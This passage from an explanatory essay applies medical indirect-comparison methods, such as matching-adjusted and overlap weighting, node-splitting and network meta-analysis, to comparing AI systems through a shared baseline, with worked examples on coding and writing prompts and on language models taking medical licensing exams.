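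The sample doesn't have to be large. With 400 labelled prompts, the margin of error on a coding share of 40% is about 5 percentage points. Each extra point of coding raises A's lead by 0.2 points, so uncertainty about the mix adds a margin of error of about 1 point to that lead. Some buyers will also want to weight prompts by importance, if a failed coding prompt does them more harm than a badly written paragraph.

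The target mix should be settled before anyone calculates A's lead. Once both developers know that A wins when more than 40% of prompts are about coding, A's developer has a reason to argue that the share in a typical office is 60%, and B's developer to argue that it is 20%.

The analyst then has to re-estimate both gaps for the target mix. This is easy for A's gap, because suite 1 has prompt-level data. B's gap requires B's and C's results by task. With B's gaps on the two tasks, 8 and 12 points, the analyst can compare the systems on any mix of coding and writing without the shared effect modifier assumption.

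| Share of coding | A's gap | B's gap | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 12.0 | −8.0 | −11.7 to −4.3 |
| 30% (suite 2) | 8.8 | 10.8 | −2.0 | −4.8 to 0.8 |
| 40% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 | −2.6 to 2.6 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 |
| 70% (suite 1) | 15.2 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 to 15.6 |

(The intervals assume that each system disagrees with C on 30% of prompts of each kind.)

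A plot of A's lead against the share of coding prompts is more useful than any one row, because each reader can find their own mix on it. The line rises from −8 to 12 and crosses zero at 40%. Its 95% band is entirely below zero when the coding share is less than about 25%, and entirely above zero when the share is more than about 53%. A buyer whose prompts are one-third coding can therefore see that the data don't settle which system is better for them, while a buyer whose prompts are two-thirds coding can choose A with some confidence.

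With several features, the analyst can draw one line for each feature, holding the others at their target shares, or report A's lead for a few named mixes. But if B's developer gives results by task and by language separately, the analyst has to assume the effects of task and language are additive. Results for each combination, such as French coding prompts, make that assumption unnecessary.

Results by task may also show that the buyer would do better to use both systems than to pick one. On a mix of 40% coding and 60% writing, A and B each beat C by 10.4 points. Sending coding prompts to A and writing prompts to B would beat C by 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 12 = 15.2 points. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*'s router makes this kind of choice for every prompt.

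### Letting a third party set the weights

If the developers can't agree on a mix, a third party can set one. Fang and He (2026), in *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, propose that a health agency act as arbitrator and have both companies weight their data to the overlap between the two trials. (Both researchers work at AbbVie, one of the companies in the dispute over secukinumab.)

A prompt's overlap weight is the probability that a prompt with the same features comes from the other suite. Suite 1 contains 70% of the coding prompts in the two suites combined, so a coding prompt gets a weight of 0.3 in suite 1 and 0.7 in suite 2. For writing prompts, the weights are 0.7 in suite 1 and 0.3 in suite 2. Suite 1's 2,800 coding prompts then have a total weight of 840, as do its 1,200 writing prompts. In suite 2, the 1,200 coding prompts and the 2,800 writing prompts also have a total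 weight of 840 each. With these weights, both suites are half coding and half writing, and A leads by 2.0 points.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, half the overlap population is Black. Each drug raises survival in that population from 25% to 55%, an improvement of 1.30 in log-odds, so the difference between the drugs is zero. This tie comes from the symmetry of the invented numbers. Overlap weighting won't generally produce a tie, as A's 2.0-point lead shows.

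Overlap weights also waste less data. No weight can exceed 1, so a few rare prompts can't dominate the result. In the coding and writing example, each suite keeps an effective sample size of 3,360, while MAIC reduced suite 1's to 2,270. Fang and He found a much larger difference when they simulated pairs of 600-patient trials with very different populations. The two companies' MAICs had average effective sample sizes of about 50 and 62, compared with about 272 in each trial under overlap weights. In 65% of the 1,000 runs, each company's MAIC favoured its own drug. That figure is a poor guide to how common the paradox is, because Fang and He had chosen characteristics that changed the two drugs' effects in opposite directions.

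The overlap mix has two weaknesses as a target. First, Serret-Larmande and colleagues point out that restricting a comparison to the overlap changes the population the result applies to. A half-coding mix may settle an argument between developers, but it may not match what any buyer's staff send. Second, the mix depends on the sizes of the suites and is closer to the smaller suite's mix. If A's developer submitted only 400 of its prompts, with the same shares of each task, the overlap mix would be 66% coding and A's lead would grow to 5.3 points. A third party can prevent this by giving both suites the same total weight before calculating the chances.

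Fang and He describe two procedures, which differ in how much the developers reveal. In the first, the third party receives the features of every prompt in both suites, but none of the results. It calculates the weights and sends them to the developers. Each developer then calculates its weighted gap and standard error, and the third party subtracts one gap from the other.

In the second procedure, the developers don't share the features of individual prompts either. Each simulates the other's prompts from the published averages, then calculates its own weights. The third party fixes the model and random seed used for the simulation. Since each developer has only a simulated version of the other suite, the two weighted suites may not match exactly. The third party should ask both developers for the weighted average of every feature and check that the averages agree.

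A simpler option is for a third party that knows the buyer's mix to publish it and ask each developer to weight its own suite to match, using MAIC. With a target of 40% coding, both developers would report a gap of 10.4 points, so the systems would tie. Neither developer needs to know anything about the other's prompts, and the result applies to the buyer's mix. The drawback is a smaller effective sample size if one suite has few prompts of the kind the buyer sends.

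In all these arrangements, the third party needs to see the labelling rule, the version and settings of C, and each suite's weighted gap, standard error and effective sample size. The prompt text, the systems' answers and the per-prompt results can stay private. The third party has to trust the developers' labels and arithmetic, so it might reasonably ask to inspect a small random sample of prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

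Jiang and colleagues go further and recommend that companies give health agencies anonymised patient records from both trials. An agency could then compare the drugs for any population and match the combinations of characteristics as well as their averages. Sharing these records requires patients' consent and safeguards against identifying them. A third party that AI developers trust with the prompts themselves can usually do better than an indirect comparison by running A and B on both suites.

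### Which adjusted comparisons get published

Choices other than the target mix can also favour one side. In all 21 analyses that Choy and colleagues list, the sponsor made the drug for which patient records were available. Phillippo and colleagues warn that MAIC gives investigators considerable freedom to choose which variables to adjust for and whether to use the baseline at all. An analyst who can include or leave out each of ten features could run 1,024 versions of the analysis and publish the most favourable one.

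Cassidy, Harte and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of relative-efficacy estimate(s) derived from both matching-adjusted indirect comparisons*, looked for signs of such choices in published work. They collected 80 comparisons from 17 publications for which both an anchored MAIC and an unadjusted indirect comparison of the same trials were available. They measured how far each adjustment moved the estimate in favour of the product with patient data, then divided this by the distance from the unadjusted estimate to the end of its 95% interval. A value of 1 means the adjustment moved the estimate to the end of that interval.

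The median shift was 0.24 and the mean 0.34, both in favour of the product with patient data. Six estimates moved beyond the edge of the interval in that product's favour, and none moved that far in the other direction. In a wider set of 168 comparisons, some without published intervals, the adjustment shifted the estimate towards the product with patient data 109 times and towards the other product 53 times, and left it unchanged six times.

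Many of these comparisons come from the same publication, so they aren't independent. When the researchers used only the middle result from each publication, the median shift fell to 0.16. When they used each publication's least favourable result for the product with patient data, it was −0.01. The typical shift is therefore small and somewhat uncertain, but the large shifts are all in the same direction.

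Cassidy and colleagues suggest that companies publish some unsuitable MAICs because the results are favourable, and leave suitable ones unpublished when the results are not. They can't say whether the adjusted or the unadjusted estimates are closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true differences. Their search ended in February 2019. Some of the shifts may also have an honest explanation. Choy and colleagues mention that newer trials in spondyloarthritis often include patients for whom earlier drugs had failed. If a new drug works less well in such patients, weighting its trial to resemble an older one would correctly make the new drug look better.

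The coding and writing example would be an outlier in this literature. Weighting moves the estimate from 4.4 points in A's favour to 2.0 points against it, a shift of −2.7 on Cassidy and colleagues' scale, and A's developer would have little reason to publish the weighted result. Cassidy and colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted and unadjusted results side by side, and want assessors to ask questions when a company offers no adjusted analysis. A buyer who receives only the 4.4-point lead from A's developer should ask for the share of coding in suite 1 and for A's gap on each task.

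## Checking the result against other evidence

After weighting, A is 2.0 points behind B on suite 2's mix, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to 0.8. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts each suite contained, so it would look much the same if B's developer had run C differently or if the analyst had missed an effect modifier. The analyst can check for such errors by using the existing data and by running A and B on a few hundred prompts.

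### Predicting C's score on suite 2

The earlier check on C's identity used its pass rates by task to predict its score on suite 2. The MAIC weights allow the same check using all the matched features at once. In the coding and writing example, they raise C's pass rate on suite 1 from 53% to 57%, which matches its published score on suite 2. The standard error is 1.0 points for the prediction and 0.8 for the published score, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and a mismatch smaller than that could be due to chance.

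Suppose the summary had put C at 62% instead. Chance is unlikely to explain a 5-point mismatch, but the harm to the comparison depends on whether only C did better than expected. If suite 2's prompts are 5 points easier for every system, B passes 72.8% instead of 67.8%. B's lead over C is still 10.8 points, and the estimate of −2.0 is still correct. But if only C did better, because its settings differed or the prompts happen to suit it, B's lead shrinks to 5.8 points, and the estimate puts A ahead by 3.0 when A is really 2.0 behind.

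If both developers also tested another system, D, the analyst can distinguish these cases. If D also beats its predicted score by 5 points, the prompts are probably easier in general. If D scores as predicted, the cause is probably specific to C. The gap between D and C is a better check than D's score, because the comparison of A and B depends on gaps rather than scores. If the gap between D and C still differs between the suites after weighting, by more than chance would explain, the weighting may have missed something that also changes the gap between A and C.

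A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a difference between the suites can affect A without affecting C. Suppose 30% of suite 2's prompts ask for the answer as a table, compared with 10% of suite 1's after weighting. C does equally well on these prompts and on the rest, but A's pass rate is 10 points lower on them. C's predicted score will then match its published score exactly, even though A's true gap on suite 2's mix is 6.8 points rather than the estimated 8.8.

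Medical researchers use the placebo group for the same check. *Everolimus and sunitinib for advanced pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* weighted patients from one drug's trial to resemble those in the other's, then compared how long the two placebo groups went before their disease progressed. The check was especially useful because some placebo patients had switched to the active drug, which ruled out an anchored comparison of overall survival. The researchers still warned that unobserved differences could distort the comparison.

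Some analysts also adjust the treatment effects for the baseline group's results. *Causal inference and adjustment for reference-arm risk in indirect treatment comparison meta-analysis* applies this adjustment to drugs for HIV, diabetes and psoriasis, and reports that it can change indirect estimates considerably. With only two suites, an analyst can't estimate how the gap between a system and C depends on C's score. Even with many suites, chance variation in C's score would complicate the estimate, because a run that scores high by chance both raises C's score and shrinks the other system's gap.

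### How strong a hidden effect modifier would have to be

In the example of answers in tables, the bias formula multiplies a 20-point difference in shares by a 10-point difference in A's gap, giving a bias of 2 points. The analyst can also start from the size of A's lead or deficit and work out what hidden feature would cancel it.

| Difference the feature makes to the gap | Difference in shares that cancels A's 2.0-point deficit on suite 2's mix | Difference in shares that cancels A's 6.0-point lead on suite 1's mix |
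|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 points | Impossible |
| 10 points | 20 points | 60 points |
| 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| 40 points | 5 points | 15 points |

(The middle column concerns A's gap, which the analyst had to move to suite 2's mix. The last column concerns B's gap, which someone had to move to suite 1's.)

The task is known to have moved A's gap by 6.4 points. A hidden feature with less than a third of that effect could erase B's lead on suite 2's mix, but erasing A's lead on suite 1's mix would take one almost as strong as the task. An analyst who has already matched the features most likely to matter can therefore be fairly confident in A's lead but not in B's.

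The calculation is more informative when suite 1 records the feature and only the summary of suite 2 leaves it out. Suppose A's gap is 10 points larger on prompts that include a sample answer, and such prompts make up 30% of suite 1 after weighting. A would match B if such prompts made up 50% of suite 2. The analyst can then ask B's developer whether more than half of its prompts include a sample answer. The developer may be willing to answer that even if it won't release a full breakdown.

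The shares to compare are those after weighting. In the earlier example, weighting by task reduced the French share of suite 1 from 50% to 37%. If A's gap were 10 points larger on French prompts than on the others, the estimate of A's gap would be 1.3 points too low.

Several weak features can also distort the estimate as much as one strong one. Four features that each shift the estimate by half a point will shift it by 2 points in total if they all act in the same direction. The shifts would tend to cancel if their directions were random, but a developer who picks prompts that suit its own system makes them all go the same way.

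### A small head-to-head test

If A and B are both available, the analyst can run them on the same new prompts. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is about

n = 7.85 × (r − d²) / d²,

where d is the true difference between A and B, r is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them passes, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

| True difference | If A and B disagree on 30% of prompts | If they disagree on 15% |
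|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,900 | 2,900 |
| 4 points | 1,500 | 730 |
| 8 points | 360 | 180 |
| 12 points | 160 | 70 |

If A and B disagree on 30% of prompts, confirming B's 2.0-point lead would therefore take more prompts than either suite contains. But the lead is small only because A's 12-point advantage in coding offsets most of its 8-point disadvantage in writing. Testing 160 coding prompts and 360 writing prompts would give a good chance of detecting each difference. A buyer would learn more from those 520 prompts than from a test that reported only an overall average.

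The prompts should come from the target mix, or from each task separately if the analyst will weight the results afterwards. To check the indirect comparison, the analyst should run A and B with the settings their developers used. A buyer who mainly wants to choose a system should instead use the settings their own staff will have, but the change in settings could then explain any disagreement with the indirect estimate.

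Suppose the 520 prompts, weighted to 30% coding, put A behind by 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.4. The direct and indirect estimates then differ by 1.0 point, and the margin of error for that difference is

1.96 × √(2.4² + 1.42²) = 5.5 points.

The test doesn't contradict the indirect estimate, but it could easily have missed an error of 3 or 4 points. It can detect a larger one. Bucher's unadjusted estimate of +4.4 differs from the direct result by 7.4 points, which is more than chance would readily explain.

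When the two estimates are compatible, the analyst can average them, weighting each by one divided by its variance, as Chaimani and colleagues describe. Here the combined estimate is −2.3 points, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1. If the two clearly disagreed, averaging them would hide the disagreement. The direct estimate would then usually be the better guide for the prompts tested, because it doesn't depend on C or on having listed the right effect modifiers.

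### Networks with closed loops

Direct and indirect estimates can also be compared in a network of existing studies. If one suite tested A against C, another tested B against C, and a third tested A against B, the three comparisons form a closed loop, and the difference between A and B can be estimated directly from the third suite and indirectly from the first two. In a larger network, node-splitting makes this check for one pair at a time. It estimates the difference once from the studies that tested both members of the pair and once from the rest of the network, then compares the two estimates (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*).

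The comparisons in the loop have to come from separate studies. If a single suite tested A, B and C on the same prompts, A's lead over B would always equal A's lead over C minus B's lead over C, even if the suite were flawed. A leaderboard that gives fifty models the same questions therefore can't test whether indirect comparisons work, even though it contains thousands of loops.

Even with separate studies, the test often misses real disagreement. Veroniki, Mavridis and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of a loop of evidence that affect detection and estimation*, simulated a loop typical of published medical networks, with eight trials and about 2,000 patients. When the direct and indirect odds ratios really differed by 35%, the usual test detected the difference only 14% of the time. Another way of calculating the standard errors raised this to 21%, but it gave false alarms 11% of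 the time instead of 5%.

In an example from gum surgery, Tu and colleagues compared guided tissue regeneration with and without a bone graft, measuring how much each reduced the depth of the pockets around the teeth. The direct trials favoured adding the graft by 0.10 mm, while the indirect evidence favoured leaving it out by 0.55 mm. This disagreement of 0.65 mm wasn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.7 mm, and the techniques in the network reduced pocket depth by only 0.9 to 1.3 mm more than a plain flap operation. Chaimani and colleagues advise checking whether the interval includes disagreements large enough to matter, instead of relying on the p-value.

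### How often the estimates disagree in medicine

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) published the first large study of the question, *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*. They collected 112 networks, with a total of 1,552 trials, in which two treatments had been compared both directly and through a third. Using Bucher's method for the indirect estimates, they found significant disagreement in 16 networks, or 14% (95% interval 9% to 22%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. Their earlier, smaller study had found significant disagreement in 3 of 44.

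In the 65 networks that compared a newer or more intensive treatment with an older or milder one, the errors in the indirect estimates didn't systematically favour either treatment. Direct and indirect estimates disagreed more often when there were few trials and when the outcome was subjective. Both findings are discouraging for AI evaluations, which may have just one test suite on each side and often rely on human raters or a language model to grade the answers.

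Direct and indirect comparisons also led to different conclusions because indirect estimates are less precise, which is a less worrying reason. Of 39 direct comparisons that found a significant difference, only 13 had an indirect comparison that found the same. Many indirect comparisons would miss a real difference even without any bias. Song and colleagues note that a direct comparison is four times as precise for the same total sample, which agrees with the earlier calculation for A and B. In one network, though, the two methods gave significant results in opposite directions.

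Later work found a similar rate. In *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) tested 201 networks of at least four treatments, checking each network as a whole. They found significant inconsistency in 14% of the networks at the usual 5% threshold and in 20% at a 10% threshold.

They estimated that 12% to 20% of the networks were truly inconsistent, assuming that the test detects only 50% to 80% of inconsistent networks. Those detection rates may be too high, given how rarely the loop test succeeded in the 2014 simulation. If the test detected only 30%, the same calculation would give 36%. The simulation used a different test, so it can't establish the right detection rate here, but the true rate of inconsistency could be well above 20%.

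It is hard to tell in advance which comparisons will fail. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, found that ratings of how similar the trials looked didn't predict disagreement between direct and indirect results well enough. An analyst who has filled in every row of the checklist for C should therefore still do the other checks.

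There is less evidence on MAIC. In *Matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) results confirmed by head-to-head trials*, Signorovitch, Diels and colleagues checked earlier MAICs of the psoriasis drug guselkumab and two rivals against direct trials, and report that the trials confirmed the MAIC results. This is encouraging, but it is a single case study. Most of its authors worked for Janssen, which sells guselkumab, and the lead author had introduced MAIC.

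### Language models on medical questions

Two network meta-analyses of language models answering medical questions show how these checks work or fail on AI systems. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

Wang and colleagues pooled 105 studies of objective questions, covering 30 models and 33,838 multiple-choice questions. Using node-splitting, they found that direct and indirect estimates differed significantly for three pairs: Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4 (p = 0.04), Perplexity and people (p = 0.04), and Bing chat and people (p = 0.004). About one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so the first two results are weak evidence of a problem, while the third is stronger evidence.

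Two of the three pairs involve people, which may not be a coincidence. The human test-takers included medical students in one study and plastic surgery residents in another, so the human baseline varied. The models may have changed too. Wang and colleagues excluded studies that accessed models through a programming interface. That leaves mostly public chat products, which companies can update without changing the name.

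With tests this weak, a p-value above 0.05 means only that they didn't detect a disagreement, but they took it to mean that consistency was good.

The rankings also differed by medical specialty. ChatGPT-4 ranked first in dentistry, with Bard second, but Bard ranked first in orthopaedics, where ChatGPT-4 wasn't among the top three. This could be effect modification, but the rankings alone can't establish it. Tu and colleagues point out that subgroups may contain different sets of treatments, which makes their results hard to compare, and a rank depends on which other models are included. In oncology, ChatGPT-4 ranked above ChatGPT-4o with a ranking score of 0.9002 against 0.8998, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is effectively a tie. A single study could also strongly affect the rankings. In one study of 120 orthopaedic questions, Bard answered all of them correctly and did significantly better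 than ChatGPT-4. A better test would estimate the gap between the same two models in each specialty, with a margin of error for how much that gap changes between specialties.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came to be compared with GPT-4

Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, pooled 120 evaluations from 41 studies. Their network puts DeepSeek-R1 10.7 points ahead of GPT-4, although none of the studies tested the two together. These are the studies that link DeepSeek-R1 to the rest of the network:

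| Exam | Language | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 323 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o1, LLaMA-405B |
| China | Chinese | 600 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o |
| United States | English | 325 | GPT-o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 |

One route to GPT-4 runs through GPT-o1, using two sets of questions from the American exam. The other runs through GPT-4o. It takes DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o on the Chinese exam and adds GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4, which comes from six studies of exams in English, Chinese and Japanese. The second route is valid only if the gaps between these models are about the same on all those exams. (LLaMA-405B provides no further route, because the only other study to include it tested nothing but LLaMA models.)

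The same three studies compare each pair of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o1 and GPT-4o directly, forming a closed loop. An analyst could therefore test whether the Chinese result fits the American ones by comparing DeepSeek-R1's measured gap from GPT-o1 with the gap implied by the other two studies. The paper doesn't report this test, which would have been weak. If each model answered about 92% of the questions correctly, the two gaps would have to differ by almost 7 percentage points for the difference to be significant, ignoring any precision gained from pairing.

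The network contains no independent check on the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4. Every route between them passes through a study that tested both, so setting those studies aside leaves no indirect evidence.

Kasagga and colleagues also estimated each model's lead with a regression that adjusts for the exam.

| Model | Lead over GPT-4 in the network (95% interval) | Lead over GPT-4 in the regression (95% interval) |
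|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7 points (3.6 to 9.8) | 9.1 points (5.5 to 12.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.7 points (1.9 to 19.4) | 12.7 points (5.2 to 20.3) |
| GPT-o1 | 12.8 points (5.1 to 20.6) | 12.1 points (4.5 to 19.8) |

The two methods' estimates differ by up to 2.4 points and rank DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o1 in opposite orders. The network uses gaps between models within a study, while the regression uses the models' scores. A study that gave 1,062 Chilean exam questions to GPT-4o alone adds nothing to the network's estimate of GPT-4o's lead, but it does affect the regression. Chaimani and colleagues warn against pooling single treatment groups across trials, because this loses the comparison within each trial. The regression adjusts for differences in difficulty between exams, but not between years of the same exam. The network estimates are therefore preferable, although the intervals are wide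 enough to cover the differences between the methods. Because both methods draw on largely the same studies, their rough agreement is not a check in the way that node-splitting is.

### Why the language coefficients don't test effect modification

In a second regression, Kasagga and colleagues replaced the exam with its language. Scores were 8.0 points lower in Chinese than in English, 7.2 lower in Japanese and 6.7 higher in German, and all three differences were significant. It is tempting to conclude that language affects how the models compare. But the regression has the form

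score = constant + effect of the model + effect of the language.

The regression has 22 coefficients besides the constant, 15 for the models and 7 for the languages. It has none for combinations of model and language, so each language raises or lowers every model's predicted score by the same amount. If the regression predicts that GPT-4o leads GPT-4 by 9 points in English, it must also predict a 9-point lead in Chinese, whatever the data.

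The language coefficients therefore measure a prognostic feature, but that feature may not be language, because all the Japanese results come from the Japanese exam and all the German results from the German exam. The coefficients for those exams, −7.3 and +7.1 points, are almost the same as those for the languages.

The regression's good fit does not show that the gaps are constant either. Model and language together explain 87% of the variation between studies, but most of that could come from large differences between old and new models. Chance does not account for 89% of the remaining variation, and some of that 89% could come from models having different strengths in different languages.

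The choice of percentage points matters here too. If GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer were the same multiple of GPT-4's in both languages, its lead would grow from 9.1 points in English to 12.9 in Chinese, because GPT-4 scores lower in Chinese. The regression instead assumes that the lead is the same number of points in both languages.

To test effect modification, an analyst would calculate the gap between two models in each study that gave both the same questions, then regress that gap on the language:

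gap in study j = a + b × Lⱼ + error,

where Lⱼ is 1 for a Chinese exam and 0 for an English one. The coefficient b estimates how much the gap changes, just as it does for a feature of single prompts. More precise studies should count for more, and the error should allow for real differences between studies as well as chance. Adding a term for each combination of model and language to the original regression would also work, provided it has a separate constant for each set of questions.

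GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the best pair for such a test, because 17 of the studies tested both, in seven languages. Only six studies tested both GPT-4o and GPT-4, so a change of several points could go undetected. The regression is impossible for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, because no study measured the gap between them. Giving GPT-4 the 600 Chinese questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered would provide the first measurement.
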